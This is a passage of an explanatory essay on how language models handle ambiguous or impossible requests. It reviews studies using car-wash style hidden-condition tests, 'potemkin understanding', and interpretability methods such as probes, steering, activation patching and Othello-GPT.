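| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it often used one that didn't. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters agreed.

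An experiment with seven smaller models, whose probabilities the researchers could read, suggests that a model can answer correctly without treating the need for the car as decisive. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking faded with distance, as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas distance would have made no difference if the need for the car had been decisive. That need only shifted their preferences towards driving at every distance. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking to the car wash. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving, but its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

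Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that people could no longer reproduce the car-wash failure because models had learned the example from the internet. That may be true of the original question, but models still often get similar ones wrong. In July 2026, the ten models chose the cautious option 73% of the time when some object had to be at the destination, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of hidden condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

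A test of when models ask for clarification needs pairs of similar requests, such as the earlier ones for a flight to Georgia and a font like Georgia. Testers also have to be careful about graders. Li and colleagues had a model grade some of the replies. When they told it about the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the condition didn't apply.

### Having the knowledge and failing to use it

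A model that can explain how a car wash works presumably knows that the car has to be there. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether models miss such facts because they don't know them. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as one to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate.

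GPT-5.5 pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead with 45.5% of the requests. It missed the problem in 32.4%, and in 21.7% it noted the problem but went ahead anyway. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 noted the problem but went ahead with 44%. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already got wrong.

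They then returned to cases where a model had noted the problem and complied, and asked the model about the relevant fact without the distracting task. The models could often supply it, so at least some of these failures happen because a model doesn't apply a fact it can state.

In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues introduced the term "potemkin understanding" for a related pattern, in which a model explains a concept correctly but then misapplies it in ways that no person who understood the explanation would. The models described earlier, which could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but not write one, are an example. If models often fail this way, a correct definition or a high bar exam score is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

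The trivia results look similar, since models could label a question ambiguous and then answer it as if it were clear, but this isn't necessarily a misuse of the concept. A person who notices an ambiguity may also answer according to the more likely meaning, and training gives models a reason to do the same. A clearer case of potemkin understanding would be a model that explains that "Georgia" could be the country or the state, asks which one the traveller means, is told "the country", and then books a flight to Atlanta, in the state.

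How serious these failures are depends partly on what counts as understanding. For Queloz and Beckmann, a model understands only if it reliably uses its internal machinery in the right cases. A model that states the problem and then ignores it doesn't meet that requirement, at least for that request. On an ability-based account, the failures show that the ability is inconsistent, but the model may still have some understanding.

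Defenders of the models point out that people make such mistakes too. In Opper's survey, 10,000 people answered the car-wash question by choosing "walk" or "drive", and only 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5 was right in seven of ten tries. Some people may have tapped a button without reading carefully. Others may have assumed, as Grice would expect of a cooperative listener, that nobody would ask unless walking was a real option.

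The 28.5% of people who answered wrongly presumably know what a car wash is, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't. Repeated failure is stronger evidence, and 33 of the 53 models were wrong all ten times. Wunderlich reports only one answer from each person, so the survey can't show how many people would have repeated the mistake.

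## What happens inside a model when a request is ambiguous

When a model picks one reading of an ambiguous request without saying so, its reply doesn't show whether it registered the other reading. Researchers therefore look for signs of the other reading in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a request and producing a reply. On an internal-model account, any understanding would have to be in these activations.

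### How researchers read and change activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Components called attention heads copy information into a token's list from the tokens before it. In "I want to hike in Georgia", the list for "Georgia" can therefore contain information about "hike", but not about any word that comes later.

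To train a probe (a simple classifier) for ambiguity, researchers run the model on questions labelled ambiguous or clear, record the activations x, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · x + b

is positive for the ambiguous questions and negative for the clear ones. (Here w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.) Then they try the probe on new questions.

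A probe that works shows only a correlation. If the ambiguous questions were the only ones in the data without a question mark, a probe could get every answer right just by detecting question marks. Even if the probe has found information about ambiguity, the model may not use it.

To test what causes what, researchers have to change the activations. In steering, they add a direction v to the activations while the model is running,

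x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength, and see how the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known case involving Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activation that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

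In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the second output shifts towards the first, those activations help determine the output. The model produces the copied activations itself, whereas strong steering can force it into states that never arise in normal use.

### Neurons that predict ambiguity

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used probes and steering on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired unclear questions from the test sets AmbigQA and SituatedQA with clearer versions. For example, they paired "Who was the president in 1989?", which is underspecified rather than ambiguous, with "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?"

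For each question, they averaged the activations at layer 14 over all the tokens. They trained the probes on 400 questions of each kind and tested them on 1,000 more of each. The probes were right 91% to 97% of the time. Methods that relied on what the models wrote or predicted, including CLAM's, were right 47% to 62% of the time on the same task.

Zhang and colleagues call each position in the list of activations a "neuron". They found that the probes depended mainly on one neuron in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama. New probes that used only those neurons did almost as well.

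They then steered the models on 500 questions from each test set that the models had originally answered directly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether the new replies were abstentions. The table gives the results for AmbigQA:

| Model | Neurons found | Probe accuracy, all neurons | Probe accuracy, those neurons only | Abstentions after steering those neurons | Abstentions after steering all neurons |
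|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 91% | 89% | 52% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93% | 90% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95% | 92% | 13% | 54% |

Steering the same neurons in the opposite direction made Llama answer 56% of the questions on which it had abstained, Mistral 20% and Gemma 18%.

### Missing words or multiple meanings

The judge in this experiment had to accept as abstentions both clarifying questions and refusals for lack of information, such as a reply that the model has no real-time data. When Zhang and colleagues steered Gemma on a question about the current prime minister of Iraq, it gave a reply of that kind. Llama, asked for the most viewed video on YouTube, said that it couldn't search for a specific video. Only Mistral, asked who had won the most men's world cups, said that the answer depended on the context, but it didn't offer the user a choice of sports.

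The choice of steering direction also makes the result harder to interpret. The direction came from comparing activations for unclear questions that the model had declined to answer with activations for clear questions. Those two groups differ both in ambiguity and in whether the model was about to answer, so the direction may partly or wholly represent declining to answer. Comparing unclear questions that the model declined with unclear questions that it answered would have separated ambiguity from declining.

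The probes have a different problem. The clear questions are mostly longer than the ambiguous ones, since adding "in Russia" removes a doubt but also adds two words. A probe could do well by detecting that a question is short or has no place name, whether or not the model represents the question as having several answers. The probes' accuracy also levelled off before layer 5, and in Gemma a single neuron was enough for over 90% by layer 2. A model might detect a missing place name that early, but working out that many countries had presidents in 1989 would presumably take more processing.

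Zhang and colleagues didn't compare questions of equal length. They showed that a probe trained on one test set works on the other, but the clear questions in both sets have added details. The probes also labelled 89% to 99% of 1,000 trivia questions from a third source as clear, and most of those questions were clear. This would count against the length explanation if the trivia questions were as short as the unclear ones, but Zhang and colleagues don't give their lengths.

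The length explanation is more plausible because the single neuron that Zhang and colleagues found in Mistral, number 2070, matches the position where Mistral 7B has unusually large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activations in language models are often thousands of times larger than a typical one. These "massive activations" occur at the first token and sometimes a few others, always in the same few positions in each token's list of activations, and barely change with the input.

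Averaging over tokens could turn a nearly constant value into a measure of length. Suppose the neuron has a value of 300 at the first token and roughly 0 at the others (invented figures). Its average is 30 for a question of 10 tokens and 20 for a question of 15. A probe with a threshold of 25 would tell the two apart without any information about their meaning. The depth also fits this explanation, since Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced the massive activations in Llama 3 8B to layer 2 in *House of Cards*, and Sun and colleagues found them at the same layer in Mistral 7B.

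This explanation is a conjecture that none of these studies tested. Sun and colleagues used earlier releases of Mistral 7B than Zhang and colleagues did. The match also provides no evidence about the neurons in Llama and Gemma.

If the conjecture is right, it also affects the steering results. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced the massive activations in a newer release of Mistral 7B with their average values, and the model predicted text exactly as well as before. When they set the same activations to zero, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to about 26 million from about 5. A neuron of this kind carries almost no information about the question, but the model can't work without it. Changing it might disturb the model's replies to any question, clear or ambiguous.

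Zhang and colleagues didn't steer other neurons by a similar amount, or steer the model on clear questions to see if it abstains on those too. Both tests would help to rule out general disturbance as the cause of the abstentions. But general disturbance doesn't easily explain why steering one way produced abstentions and the other way produced answers. The researchers probably found neurons that affect whether a model answers, though it is much less certain that those neurons represent ambiguity.

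A stricter test would use pairs of requests of the same length, such as "Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon" and "Find me a cheap flight to Portugal soon". If a probe trained on Zhang and colleagues' questions could tell these apart, it would be detecting something other than length or a missing place name.

### One word with two senses

Studying words with several senses avoids some of these problems, because the word itself stays the same. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) examined words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and words that have gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse". They compared a model's activations for "mouse" in a sentence about a cat chasing a mouse across a kitchen and in a sentence about replacing the batteries in a wireless mouse. They tested three models,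 GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B, which range from 117 million to 32 billion parameters.

In all three models, the activations for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. In Qwen, for example, the median distance between the activations for the two senses of words like "bank" was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones, where 0 means that the activations point in the same direction. The model's next-word predictions, however, kept moving apart until the final layers.

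Activation patching showed that the differences affected the model's predictions. Scott and colleagues chose pairs of sentences for which the model's ten most likely next tokens overlapped by less than 40%, then swapped activations between the two sentences. After a swap in the early layers, 23% to 41% of the model's top ten tokens matched those for the sentence that the activations came from, so the swap had changed little. The match rose to 56% to 79% after a swap in the middle layers and to about 95% in the late layers.

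The high figure for the late layers partly reflects where the swap happens. The model is about to use those activations to make its prediction, so almost any difference between them will affect the result. The middle layers are a better test because many more layers of processing follow, and the model can still draw on the other words in the original sentence. Even there, the prediction usually followed the swapped-in activations.

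Some of the example sentences are less suitable. One pair for the patching test was "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A model's activations for a word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so its activations at "bank" are identical in both sentences, and swapping them would do nothing.

It is also unclear how much of the distance is due to the difference between the word's two senses. Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found that changing the word order produced a smaller difference. But those two sentences contain the same words, whereas the sentences about the two kinds of mouse have little in common. A better comparison would have been the word "mouse" in two unrelated sentences about computer mice.

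Despite these weaknesses, the study is evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat it is writing about. However, the study's sentences were meant to make clear which sense applied, so the experiment is about how models resolve an ambiguity. "Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon" doesn't make clear whether Georgia is the US state or the country, and a model that offers both places has to use both senses.

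### Competing tasks

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) present evidence of two readings competing inside a model. They studied attention heads whose output, translated into words, described the model's task. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B had to name a capital city, certain heads produced "city" and "cities". When it had to give the opposite of "push", others produced "opposite" and "reverse".

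On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or just gave examples of it. The heads also influenced the answers. When Yang and colleagues strengthened them on prompts the model had got wrong, it got some of those prompts right.

One experiment on ambiguity used prompts such as "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The model is supposed to name each product's maker, so the correct answer is Dodge, which made the car in *The Blues Brothers*. But "North Korea" could be either the maker of the Hwasong-6, a missile, or its country of origin. The model answered "America". Prompts like this one activated the attention heads for "maker" more weakly, and those for "country" more strongly, than prompts with clear examples did.

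Yang and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They measured the competing activity, but they didn't block the heads for "country" to see whether the model would then answer "Dodge". The measurements also show only a tendency across many prompts. Some prompts may have activated mainly one set of heads and some mainly the other, so the results don't establish that both readings were active at once in a single run.

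If both readings were active, the competition between them would help explain why models guess without saying so. The model in this example completed the pattern with a country and didn't mention that the prompt could be read in two ways. Similarly, a chatbot might list flights to Atlanta after only weakly representing Georgia the country. To offer a choice, a model needs some further process that turns competing readings into a question.

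### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to judge how much understanding such findings could indicate. They take understanding something to mean grasping how things connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

In conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions or appearances of the same thing. The main example is the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to "the colored bridge in SF" as well as to the name, and activated most strongly only for that bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects such concepts into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and keeps track of facts that change. In principled understanding, a model has found a rule that connects many facts and no longer has to memorise them.

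Their example of the third tier is a tiny model that researchers trained to add on a circle of 113 numbers, like hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new sums, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all of them right. The researchers found that it was now treating each number as an angle and combining the angles with trigonometric formulas. It had moved from a method like LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, to one like EQUATION.

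The findings on ambiguity mostly belong to the first tier. The word-sense study shows a model separating two things that share a name, which is half of having a concept. The other half would be connecting, for example, "Georgia" with "the country south of Russia" and with a picture of Tbilisi. The heads that Yang and colleagues found come closer to that because they respond to the same task in different wordings. Zhang and colleagues' neurons might represent the concept of an unclear question, but if they only track length, they don't belong in any tier.

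If a model used its knowledge to offer "Tbilisi or Atlanta?", it would be drawing on the second tier, because it would have to connect each Georgia with a city. The third tier would require something like a general procedure for finding what a request leaves unspecified, one that also worked for two invented villages with the same name. None of these studies looked for such a procedure.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the tiers coexist with cruder mechanisms in the same model. A chatbot might use a memorised reply for "Georgia" and work out the alternatives for a less famous name, so finding one mechanism doesn't show that the model uses it for every request.

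### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Researchers examined the main objection to probes using Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them to their own colour. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but nearly all the moves the model produced were legal, even after an opening that the researchers had left out of its training.

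Li and colleagues' probes used the activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. But simple probes of the form w · x + b had failed, and the ones that worked were small neural networks. This left it unclear whether the model itself represented the board. The state of the board follows from the list of moves, so a powerful enough probe might compute the board from activations that recorded only the moves.

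Beckmann and Queloz compare this with a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A sophisticated enough program could find jet streams in the model's output, but nobody would say the model understands them.

Later work weakened the objection. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes were almost perfectly accurate when trained to detect "my disc" and "your disc" instead of "black" and "white". Such probes can do little computing, so the model must have done most of it. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar representations of the board in larger and more recent language models that they had trained on the game.

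The strongest reply came from interventions. Li and colleagues changed the model's representation of a disc from one colour to the other, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by erasing a disc from the representation. If the representation had been a by-product that the model didn't use, changing it would not have produced moves that fitted the new position.

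But in their interventions, Nanda and colleagues also found that the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb were enough when few squares were left. An Othello board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, so a model's success in tracking it doesn't show that a model can track a traveller's plans equally well.

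A further objection is that the information isn't about anything in the world, and interventions can't settle this. One version of Othello-GPT learned from random games generated by a computer. There was no physical board, so the position the model tracked existed only as a consequence of the listed moves. For "Georgia", an intervention could show that a model uses some internal state whenever it writes about Tbilisi, but explaining what connects that state to the actual country requires a theory of reference. Beckmann and Queloz draw on Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer, that training can give an internal state the function of representing something.

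### From readings to choices

None of these experiments follows an open-ended request from two readings inside the model to the choices the model offers. Zhang and colleagues changed whether a model answered, but not which alternatives it mentioned. Scott and colleagues swapped senses that the context had already settled, and Yang and colleagues observed a competition that ended in a single wrong answer.

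An experiment could close this gap with a model that usually replies "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" to the flight request. Researchers would look for separate representations of the country and the state in the activations for the request, then suppress the one for the country. If the model used that representation to write its question, it should assume the traveller means Atlanta, or at least stop mentioning Tbilisi. If it still replied "Tbilisi or Atlanta?", it would probably be using a stored phrase or some other mechanism. Patching in the activations for "Birmingham" should change the choices to England and Alabama.

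A model may also start asking which place the user means before it has represented both. It might begin "Do you mean" because the request resembles others that led to questions, produce "Tbilisi", and only then represent "Atlanta" as a likely way to finish the sentence. To test for this, researchers would have to suppress the second reading before the first word of the reply and see whether the model still asked.
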